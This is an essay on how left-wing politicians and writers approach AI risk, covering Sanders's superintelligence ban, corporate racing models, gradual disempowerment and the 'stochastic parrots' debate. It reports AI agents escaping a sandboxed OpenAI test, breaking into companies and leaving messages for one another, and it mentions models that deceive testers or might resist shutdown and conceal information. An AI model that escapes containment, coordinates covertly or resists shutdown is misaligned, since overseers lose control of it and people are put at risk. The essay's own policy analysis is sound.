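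Politicians on the left tend to assume AI will work. In spring 2026, Sanders discussed the technology with the writer Naomi Klein and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, at an event reported by Common Dreams. Sanders said Jeff Bezos wanted to replace Amazon's 600,000 workers with robots. Klein said technology executives "want to be free from their workers", partly because workers organize and push back. Khanna said British wages fell for 60 years during the Industrial Revolution while the country grew rich. Economic historians more often describe those wages as stagnant than falling, but they agree that workers waited decades for a fair share of the gains.

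### Owners with obedient machines

Klein also said that executives liked the idea of becoming trillionaires "with virtually no employees". If a company could run without staff, it would have no workers who could strike, leak documents or refuse an order, so its owners' power would be much harder to take away. This fear is therefore about power as well as lost wages.

A September 2026 column in The Progressive, a left-wing magazine, presents a hypothetical AI system that is perfectly obedient to a dictator, a military commander or a profit-seeking corporation. In a longer essay for Common Dreams, a longtime activist against war and racism asks "aligned with whom?" and argues that a system perfectly responsive to a corporation may be badly misaligned with the needs of humanity. Such a system would not be misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition. The column and the essay share several nearly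 identical sentences, so they probably count as one voice.

Merchant thinks owners already steer their models for political reasons. His example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk considered some of Grok's answers too "woke", and after a change to the system in 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Merchant believes Musk almost certainly ordered the change, though he concedes that nobody has proved it. Musk presumably did not want Grok to call itself that. As Merchant says, companies have a lot of influence over what their models produce but can never fully control them. His example therefore gives some support both to the fear that AI will obey its owners and to the fear that it won't.

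Governments can also use obedient machines. Klein described people protesting immigration raids who found that federal agents already knew their names and addresses, apparently from scanning faces and license plates.

### Machines that nobody controls

The activist writing in Common Dreams once considered AI less urgent than war or climate change and says many progressives still do. A series of security failures in the summer of 2026 changed the activist's mind. OpenAI had given AI agents a difficult task in a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into several companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also left messages for one another on a shared board inside OpenAI's systems. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own models.

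The systems pursued the objectives they had been given, using methods their creators neither expected nor controlled, which is close to how AI safety researchers describe the problem. None of this shows that AI is conscious or evil, and the activist says the argument doesn't need it to be. But the evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the companies were testing the models' hacking skills. In Meta's case, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a mistake in setting up the test gave the model internet access. These failures are good evidence that companies can't reliably contain their models, but weaker evidence that a model would try to escape human control permanently.

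Established campaign groups have taken up the subject too. Food & Water Watch, best known for opposing fracking and water privatization, has a petition for a ban on superintelligence. The petition, *Congress*, says top AI scientists see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Some do, but the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

### Bernie Sanders's path to a ban

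Sanders has expressed all three fears, and his proposals show how their order changed. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's labor committee estimated in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and they blamed "Big Tech oligarchs" in its title. They had used ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation a machine could do, so the estimate is weak evidence, but it shows that Sanders was worried about job losses.

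By late 2025, Sanders was already aware of the fear of losing control of AI. In his Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he listed the economy, politics, warfare, the environment and the raising of children among the things AI would transform. Only then did he mention "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet.

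In March 2026 he put all these concerns into a single bill, which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passed certain laws. The conditions include government approval of AI systems before release, measures to prevent job losses and a public share in the economic gains, according to Gizmodo. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect workers, the environment and humanity's survival.

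By April, Sanders ranked losing control of AI above its other dangers. On 29 April he brought American and Chinese AI experts to the Capitol to discuss that risk, and called for progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence. After going through the threats to jobs, privacy, young people and elections, he warned that "the human race could lose control over this technology with catastrophic consequences", as quoted in a Common Dreams essay.

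In June, Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies, so that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" would not decide the technology's future, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A one-time tax on the companies' stock would pay for a sovereign wealth fund, and every American would receive a $1,000 dividend. Public ownership would change who profits from AI and who has a say in it. But a partly public company could lose control of its AI as easily as a private one, and the dividends would give citizens a reason to want the industry to grow.

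### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. According to the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the act is meant to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The phrase combines the left's usual opponent, oligarchs, with the danger that worries AI safety researchers, loss of human control.

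The definition of superintelligence changed before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from the day of the announcement, included any system that matched or exceeded human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company's lawyer could have argued that this covered products already on sale. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the official release from 23 September, narrows this to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the government. Even the narrower definition is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, since a system would need only a small lead over humans to qualify.

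The ban would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the details of the House version:

- The pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the department's head would adjust every year.
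- Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released.
- People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice the threshold amount of computing to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The pause would therefore stop work on much more than the most advanced models. People could probably keep using today's chatbots, but the rule against modifying them might make it harder for companies to fix faults.

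After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. The government could force a company that broke the law to dissolve, which the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

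Another provision bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests, so which systems the ban covered would depend heavily on how the department interpreted it.

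The sponsors' summaries of the bill list no measures on jobs, wages or the ownership of AI companies. When Casar introduced it, he warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". But an AI safety advocate with no interest in socialism could have written the bill's main provisions.

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".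 Casar said that others, including some in the technology industry, objected to an American pause without an international agreement.

Neither version of the bill has got out of committee. The Senate version, S. 5493, is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor of the House bill, said that a pause and a ban should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. The new bills would then need the signature of a president who opposes mandatory licensing of AI models, or enough votes to override his veto.

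### Fearing the owners but not the machines

Some writers on the left share Sanders's view of employers and owners but not his fear of losing control. The Common Dreams essay that quotes his April speech, for example, accepts that the harms he listed are real and getting worse, but argues that films such as *2001* and *The Matrix* have taught people to imagine a superior mind as cunning and ruthless. It calls superintelligence "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up" because, in its view, the filmmakers were really depicting the people who already run the world.

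Sanders has called AI a "runaway train with no brakes" built by the richest people in the world. The essay's writer replies that the train has owners, and that the catastrophe has already begun because a small class of men controls the technology for its own ends. The writer also distrusts the companies' accounts of escaped models, which appeared while the companies were seeking investors at valuations near a trillion dollars. This suspicion is close to the view that AI is mostly hype.

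The essay may explain why people find a hostile machine easy to imagine, but it doesn't show that companies can control what they build. The safety argument requires only that a machine have the wrong goal, not that it have a tyrant's character. The companies' financial motives are a good reason to check what they report, but a failure can be real even if the company profits from reporting it.

Merchant pays less attention to the fear of losing control. In the interview with Hayes, he mentions a faction in Silicon Valley that worries about models becoming too powerful and "going off the rails", and says it isn't really concerned about the immediate harms that he and Hayes care about. He doesn't try to refute this faction, and even notes that it wants companies to make their models more transparent and submit them to checks, which would also help expose the owners' influence that he complains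 about.

The Common Dreams report on Sanders's event with Klein and Khanna also expressed doubt about humans losing control of AI. Sanders cited warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and Khanna called this "a real risk". The reporter then wrote that an AI apocalypse reflected human anxieties more than an impending threat, and presented autonomous weapons as the real danger.

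## Can worry about corporate power carry the case for AI safety?

A person who distrusts large companies already accepts part of the case for AI safety. The corporate-power argument tries to lead that person to the conclusion that someone outside the AI companies must restrain them. It has five steps:

1. Firms maximize profit.
2. They bear only part of the harm they cause.
3. A firm racing to build advanced AI therefore spends too little on safety.
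4. Such AI could escape its maker's control.
5. People outside the firms must therefore constrain them.

A socialist will probably readily accept the claims about profit and harm, but a low opinion of companies is not a reason to believe that AI could escape control.

### An invented example

Suppose a firm is about to build a very capable AI system. Success would be worth 100 to the firm and 1,000 to the world. There is a 5% chance of a disaster instead, in which the firm would lose 100 and the world would lose 100,000. The firm could halve the risk by spending 10.

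Without the safety measure, the firm can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. With it, the firm can expect 0.975 × 100 − 0.025 × 100 = 95, before subtracting the cost of the measure. The firm would gain 5 but pay 10, so it declines. For the world, the same measure would improve the expected result from −4,050 to −1,525, a gain of 2,525. Almost all of that gain would go to people who have no part in the decision, which economists call an externality.

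The expected result for the world is still negative after the firm halves the risk. On these numbers, building the system benefits the world only if the risk is below about 1%, but the firm would go ahead at any risk below 50%. People usually use examples like this to show that firms underspend on safety, but this one also supports a ban.

Whether the safety measure is worth its cost depends on the probability of disaster. It is worthwhile for the firm if the risk exceeds 10%, and for the world if the risk exceeds about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Between those two figures, the firm's interest conflicts with the public's. Below one in 5,000, the firm is right to decline the measure even from the world's point of view. Someone who thinks there is no chance of losing control of AI can therefore believe the worst about the firm's motives and still see no reason to pay for protection against that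 danger.

### Do AI companies maximize profit?

Anthropic has tried to show that it does more than seek profit. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against returns to shareholders. Anthropic explains that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public, so it also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees. In October 2026 it published the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. The prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

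According to the same column, people who buy the shares will have no voice in running the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. A law paper described in Fortune (2026) found that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The familiar left-wing account, in which shareholders force managers to chase returns, fits this arrangement poorly, but the public has no more say than the small shareholders do.

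AI companies have also passed up some revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did badly in safety tests. By then Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for a coordinated slowdown, which they would be unlikely to do if they cared only about the next quarter's sales.

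But they have not slowed down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown that doesn't cover the whole industry. He also notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its research. The company plans to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips. It told investors that safety work was expensive but gave no figure for it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic had said earlier that in a sample week in July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety. That sounds low, though nobody knows what the right share would be.

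The claim about profit is easier to defend if it is about financial pressure rather than motives. A company can have sincere founders and still need enormous revenue to pay for computing power, and it can't give up much of that revenue without falling behind. Amodei himself has expressed discomfort at how quickly power has become concentrated in his industry (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). An advocate who says that AI executives care only about money invites an argument about their characters, which the case for AI safety doesn't need.

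### Sharing the harm and racing for the prize

Companies often avoid paying for harm they cause because nobody can trace it to them. The International AI Safety Report says that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse or delayed, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. For example, when someone puts a woman's face into a fake pornographic image, the harm falls on her rather than on the AI company or its customer.

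Extinction is a less obvious case because the owners of an AI company would die with everyone else, while a factory owner can live upstream of the pollution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors who race even though the disaster would hit them all equally. A firm that expects its rival to take the risk regardless would lose the prize by holding back and still face much of the danger.

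In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to measure how much this speeds companies up. In the model, three companies have AI that can automate machine learning engineering and are working toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves its odds of winning the market but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one company ruins all three.

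A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future income. The first term contains *N* because each of three companies counts only a third of the hazard, so it wants three times the reduction in return for waiting. The second term is the incentive to win the contest, which grows with the number of rivals, the size of the prize (*π*) and how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds (*κ*). In Gan's baseline the first term is 0.75% a month and the second about 7.5%. If the companies chose one rule to bind them all and maximize their joint payoff, they would wait in return for a reduction of only *r*, or 0.25% a month.

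The racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6%. Gan borrowed the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%.

Gan also divides the extra risk between the contest and each company's disregard for its rivals' losses. The split depends on which one the calculation removes first, but averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk in the baseline and 44% in the 25% case. A left-wing critic who blames only the disregard for rivals' losses would therefore miss much of the problem. The model leaves out losses to the public, so even the common rule may be too fast for everyone else.

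Profit-seeking doesn't always produce a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If their AI gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. When the danger is low, the firms always race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer stable. Holding back becomes harder if each firm can hide its progress until it releases a product.

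The firms in that model fear only for their profits, so they could accept a risk that the public would find intolerable. In the invented example, the firm would accept any risk below 50%. Mutual restraint also requires the firms to recognise the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that most competing AI firms seem to be putting off the problem of catastrophic risk until they reach it.

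For smaller failures, competition can even make products safer, because the market can reward safety that customers notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that lose customers' trust if their chatbot gives bad legal advice. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads such agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profit. The company that supplies the underlying AI may spend too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work. Socialists and free-market economists could both find support for their views in these results. But the model excludes catastrophic risks, so the results are little evidence about dangers that customers haven't yet experienced.

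### Why outsiders would have to act

A company that restrains itself alone achieves little in Gan's model. When one of the three companies slows to the coordinated pace, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

The voluntary accord that companies signed with Trump in September 2026 sets no such rule. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results, but the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if every company raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, all of them would also race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%.

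The companies could try to write a stricter agreement themselves, but American antitrust law might forbid it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that public safety justified their ban on competitive bidding. Each company can lawfully decide on its own to pause, but a pause that rivals can rely on needs commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, and those features would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified levels of danger, because companies would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

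The case for outside constraint is therefore fairly strong, if the danger is real. The usual objection is that the companies will write the rules. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, attacks Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. It compares the proposal to brand-name drugmakers designing an approval process that no generic drugmaker could afford. This objection is about who designs the rules and who can afford to comply, and a legislature could answer it by exempting small developers or paying for the tests.

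### Companies' motives and the loss of control

Gan's model takes the danger of AI as an input, so it can't show that AI is dangerous. If the risk were below about 12%, no level of competition would reproduce the pace that Gan assumes for racing companies, and AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are lower than that. Gan argues that those estimates also cover futures where AI develops slowly or not at all, so the risk during a full-speed race should be higher. That is reasonable, but a skeptic doubts that the full-speed race will happen.

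Anthropic's warnings to investors are a better place to look for evidence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* reports that the company named misalignment and loss of control among the dangers of more capable AI, and said its models might resist shutdown or conceal information. A company selling shares has a reason to avoid frightening buyers, but it also has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of, because investors who lose money may sue over one it left out. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understates the danger in its prospectus.

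The break-ins of summer 2026 are more useful, because outsiders can check some of them without having to trust anyone's sincerity. But they don't show whether AI will become capable enough for such a failure to threaten humanity, and evidence of corporate greed can't show that either.

### The corporation as a misaligned optimizer

The LessWrong exchange began with a comparison between AI and corporations, meant to make loss of control familiar. A large corporation can do things no individual could, and it keeps pursuing profit even when most of its employees care about other things. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* lists the results, including oil companies that deny climate change and drug companies that peddle opioids, and describes corporations as only "nominally under human control". People who have fought such a company already know what it is like to face something powerful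 with the wrong goal.

In January 2024 the socialist magazine Jacobin presented this comparison to its readers in a cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely. The story opens with Larry Page, the billionaire co-founder of Google, who has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "sentimental nonsense". In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely says he spent five months on the story and spoke or wrote to three dozen people, from Yudkowsky to the AI ethics researcher Joy Buolamwini.

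Lovely had heard left-wing friends say that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, but the comparison didn't reassure him. If ruthless pursuit of a single goal already does this much damage, he argues, a more capable agent would do more. He complains that socialists who refuse to think about future systems are "ceding their seat at the table". He later expanded the case in his book *Obsolete* (OR Books), which includes a plan for deciding AI's future democratically.

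Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same likeness. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology capitalists had imagined superintelligent AI as "a devil in their own image", as quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017). On this view, Silicon Valley fears a machine that will stop at nothing because its own companies behave that way. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build such a plant.

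The comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI has several weaknesses. Corporations are made up of people, most of whom would refuse to carry out a plan that killed their own families. Corporations are also slow, because hiring more staff doesn't make anyone think faster, and committees often make worse decisions than their best member would alone. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. AISafety.info, an introductory site, describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense. Courts can also fine a company or jail its executives, and governments and other companies are strong enough to resist it.

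Most of these differences make advanced AI look more dangerous than a company. A misaligned system might have no employees to refuse its orders, and it could work far faster than the officials trying to stop it. But these differences also weaken the comparison as a way to persuade people. Many people regard companies as greedy but more or less under control, so if they accept that AI resembles a company, they may conclude that ordinary regulation can handle it too.

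Communist states are a particular problem for the left-wing version. The Soviet Union and Mao's China did terrible damage to their environments even though they had no shareholders. A defender can reply that their factories pursued output targets as narrowly as a company pursues profit, and that citizens had even less power to object. This reply keeps the comparison but gives up the claim that profit is the cause. The argument is then that any powerful organisation will do harm if nobody can stop it. A conservative could accept that, and it applies to a government AI project as much as to OpenAI.

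### Obedient AI and uncontrollable AI

The corporate-power argument is meant to combine two fears that rest on opposite assumptions. One assumes that a company can make its AI do what it wants, and the other that it may fail to. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes Chiang's view that most fears about technology are really fears of "how capitalism will use technology". That view leaves out the possibility that capitalists will be unable to make the technology do what they want.

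The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick states the fear of obedient AI unusually clearly in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He thinks AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy by concentrating capital, and that this deserves attention because it would happen if AI "works as intended", even without misuse or malfunction.

Better control techniques would therefore reduce one danger and could increase the other, much as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned about misuse. The two dangers also have different remedies. The table shows how five common proposals apply, depending on whether people can control the AI and who owns it. "Open weights" means a developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run or change it.

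| Situation | Main danger | Remedies that could help | Remedies that do little or make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled AI, private owner | Owners use obedient AI against workers, rivals and voters | Public ownership, antitrust and open weights spread power or profits; liability covers harm that victims can trace | A pause only postpones the problem |
| Controlled AI, public owner | Officials use obedient AI against citizens | Open weights give others access; liability helps if citizens can sue the state | More public ownership adds to officials' power; antitrust rarely applies to the state |
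| Uncontrolled AI, private owner | A company loses control while racing its rivals | A pause that binds every company; liability backed by compulsory insurance | Antitrust can add racers and block a joint pause; nobody can recall open weights |
| Uncontrolled AI, public owner | A state loses control, perhaps while racing another state | A pause agreed between states | Liability means taxpayers compensate taxpayers; antitrust doesn't apply; nobody can recall open weights |

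Public ownership would reduce the risk of losing control of AI only if the public owner were more cautious than private owners. A government that owned every AI company in the country could end the race between them, but it might then race other governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival state.

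Antitrust is harder to reconcile with safety. Breaking up a dominant company limits its owner's power, but in Gan's model, companies race faster when there are more of them. Two companies devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50%, and four or five devote the maximum of 95%. The companies that make AI models may also be the wrong target, because parts of the chip supply chain are more concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) measures concentration on a scale where 10,000 means a single supplier. The use of AI models scores about 1,150, compared with 4,174 for memory chips and 8,100 for the packaging of advanced chips.

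Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute the view that AI will end up with a single dominant supplier, as railways often did. Some scholars expect that outcome because training a leading model costs a lot and answering one more question costs very little. If Goldstein and Salib are right, a traditional argument for public ownership is weaker. The companies would also keep racing, since none would gain a monopoly that let it slow down.

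Open weights take power away from a few owners, which is why some on the left favour them. But once thousands of people have a copy of a dangerous model, no authority can withdraw it. Gan nonetheless finds that an ideal form of openness, in which every company published every research finding immediately, would slow the race to the coordinated pace, because no company could get ahead by working faster. Releasing a finished model every few months falls far short of that ideal. Real companies also publish late and keep their best work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

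Liability works for ordinary harms because a company can pay for them. In the invented example, the firm would buy the safety measure if a disaster cost it more than 300 instead of 100. It would abandon the project only if a disaster cost it more than 3,500, and few firms that stand to gain 100 have that much to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that leading AI companies carry compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks. An insurer would want to see safeguards before a disaster, though a payout would be no use if the disaster killed everyone.

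A pause deals most directly with loss of control, if it covers every serious competitor. It doesn't by itself change who owns existing AI, and it could protect today's leading companies from new rivals. Some on the left want a halt to data centers for a different reason. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes Aaron Regunberg's argument that a moratorium is leverage to make companies accept democratic control. Holly Buck answers that it would change where companies build AI and who can use it, but wouldn't stop its development. If companies did accept democratic control, the moratorium could end before anyone has worked out how to keep AI itself under control.

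### Can anything close the gap?

The argument from externalities applies whether or not AI is obedient. It shows that a company will spend too little on preventing any serious danger that would mostly harm others, but it can't show that loss of control is such a danger. Advocates have used the same argument about coal smoke and bank failures, but people had already seen the harm those caused.

Concentrated power also has a more specific connection to losing control, because a powerful owner may resist shutting down a dangerous AI system. Lovely responds to the common objection that people could simply unplug such a system. He argues that by the time it was powerful enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. Its owners would have strong reason to dispute the evidence and keep it running,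 as tobacco companies did with cigarettes. This gives people who worry about corporate power a good reason to care about misalignment. However, a powerful owner only makes a failure of control more likely to last, and something else has to cause the failure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further by dropping the assumption that any AI system rebels or escapes. It starts from the fact that economies and governments depend on people. Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and around 60% of national income goes to labor. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects and keep them reasonably content. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or go on strike, but also by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters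 more than most of us realise, because we have never lived without it.

If AI replaced people in nearly all of this work, people would lose influence even if every system followed instructions. Companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose to competitors that didn't. Workers would lose the power to strike, and companies could use their growing wealth to obtain laws that let them automate more. People might live comfortably for a while on dividends or government payments, but they would have less and less say. In the worst case, the economy would serve machines so completely that people could no longer afford land, energy or food.

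A trade unionist would recognise much of this. Klein's remark that executives want to be free from their workers describes the early stages of the process. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the executives to lose control too, because the work would become too fast and complex for them to oversee, and any owner who slowed down would fall behind. So an AI system that obeyed its owner could still become part of an economy that nobody controlled.

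Their argument also raises a problem for public ownership. A state funded by AI profits has little need of its citizens, so it has little reason to listen to them. Sanders's sovereign wealth fund would send people money, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power they had when the economy needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing all this, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

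The argument from gradual disempowerment comes closest to joining the left's fear of corporate power to the fear of losing control of AI. But it rests on economic and historical reasoning, and no economy has yet stopped needing people. Voters who were losing their jobs could still vote to tax or forbid automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would by then be shaping public opinion and policy, which is plausible but hard to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises arguments of this type for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. Such arguments also require AI that can do almost everything people do, so a person who thinks the technology has peaked will reject gradual disempowerment along with superintelligence.

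On its own, the corporate-power argument can justify independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for companies that hide what their models do. Even people who think the risk is small can support these measures, since a company shouldn't be the only judge of a danger it profits from. The case for a permanent ban on superintelligence, like the one Sanders and Casar propose, also depends on the claim that companies can't learn to control very capable AI in time, for which the break-ins of 2026 are some evidence. It depends too on the claim that someone will build AI that capable, which many on the left find harder to believe.

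## Why do many on the left doubt that very capable AI is possible?

The LessWrong user who had tried the corporate-power pitch on leftists found that many assumed AI progress had already peaked. Left-wing writers make that claim too. They also claim that language models (systems like ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text) can never understand anything, that AI is a financial bubble, and that talk of danger is advertising. Only the claims about progress and understanding concern what AI can do, though all four can look like one position because the same article may make them all. Someone who believes that AI is a bubble and that talk of danger is advertising could still believe that a company will build a system it can't control.

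### Can a machine learn meaning from text?

The argument about understanding owes most to Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) separates the form of language from its meaning. Form is the observable part, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, and a listener understands the expression by working out that intention. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system that learns only by predicting text. Text contains forms but not the intentions behind them, so they argue that the model cannot learn how the two are related.

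Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and in time can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as her friend often did. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

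A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea its famous name. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. It argues that the output seems coherent because readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would when listening to a person. Much of the paper is about harms that such a model can do without understanding anything. For example, the makers of one large training set threw out every web page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, which also reduced the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. A model can also repeat the stereotypes in its training text, and people may trust it because it writes fluently.

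Part of the paper's appeal had little to do with linguistics. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute with the company over the paper. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. *Stochastic Parrots*, by Sánchez García and Gasser, took up the argument in Science for the People, a magazine for radical scientists. By early 2026 other researchers had cited the original paper about 8,000 times, according to *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay by Dan Kagan-Kans in Transformer that started another dispute.

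Neither paper shows that AI will stay weak. Bender and Koller's argument covers systems that learn only by predicting text, and companies now also reward their models for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. In a second thought experiment in the 2020 paper, Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model never sees a compiler or a sample of any program's inputs and outputs. Developers now let models run the code they write and reward them when it works, which supplies much of the missing connection between code and what it does. Bender and Koller also thought language models might become components of a system that understood language as people do.

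A lack of understanding also doesn't put a clear limit on what a system can do. A chess program has no idea what a king is, yet it beats the best human players. Bender and Koller predicted that a sensitive enough test would expose any system that had learned from the form of language alone, but current models give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. Bender could reply that the models have simply read more about bears, but that wouldn't make their advice worse.

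### Progress, money and advertising

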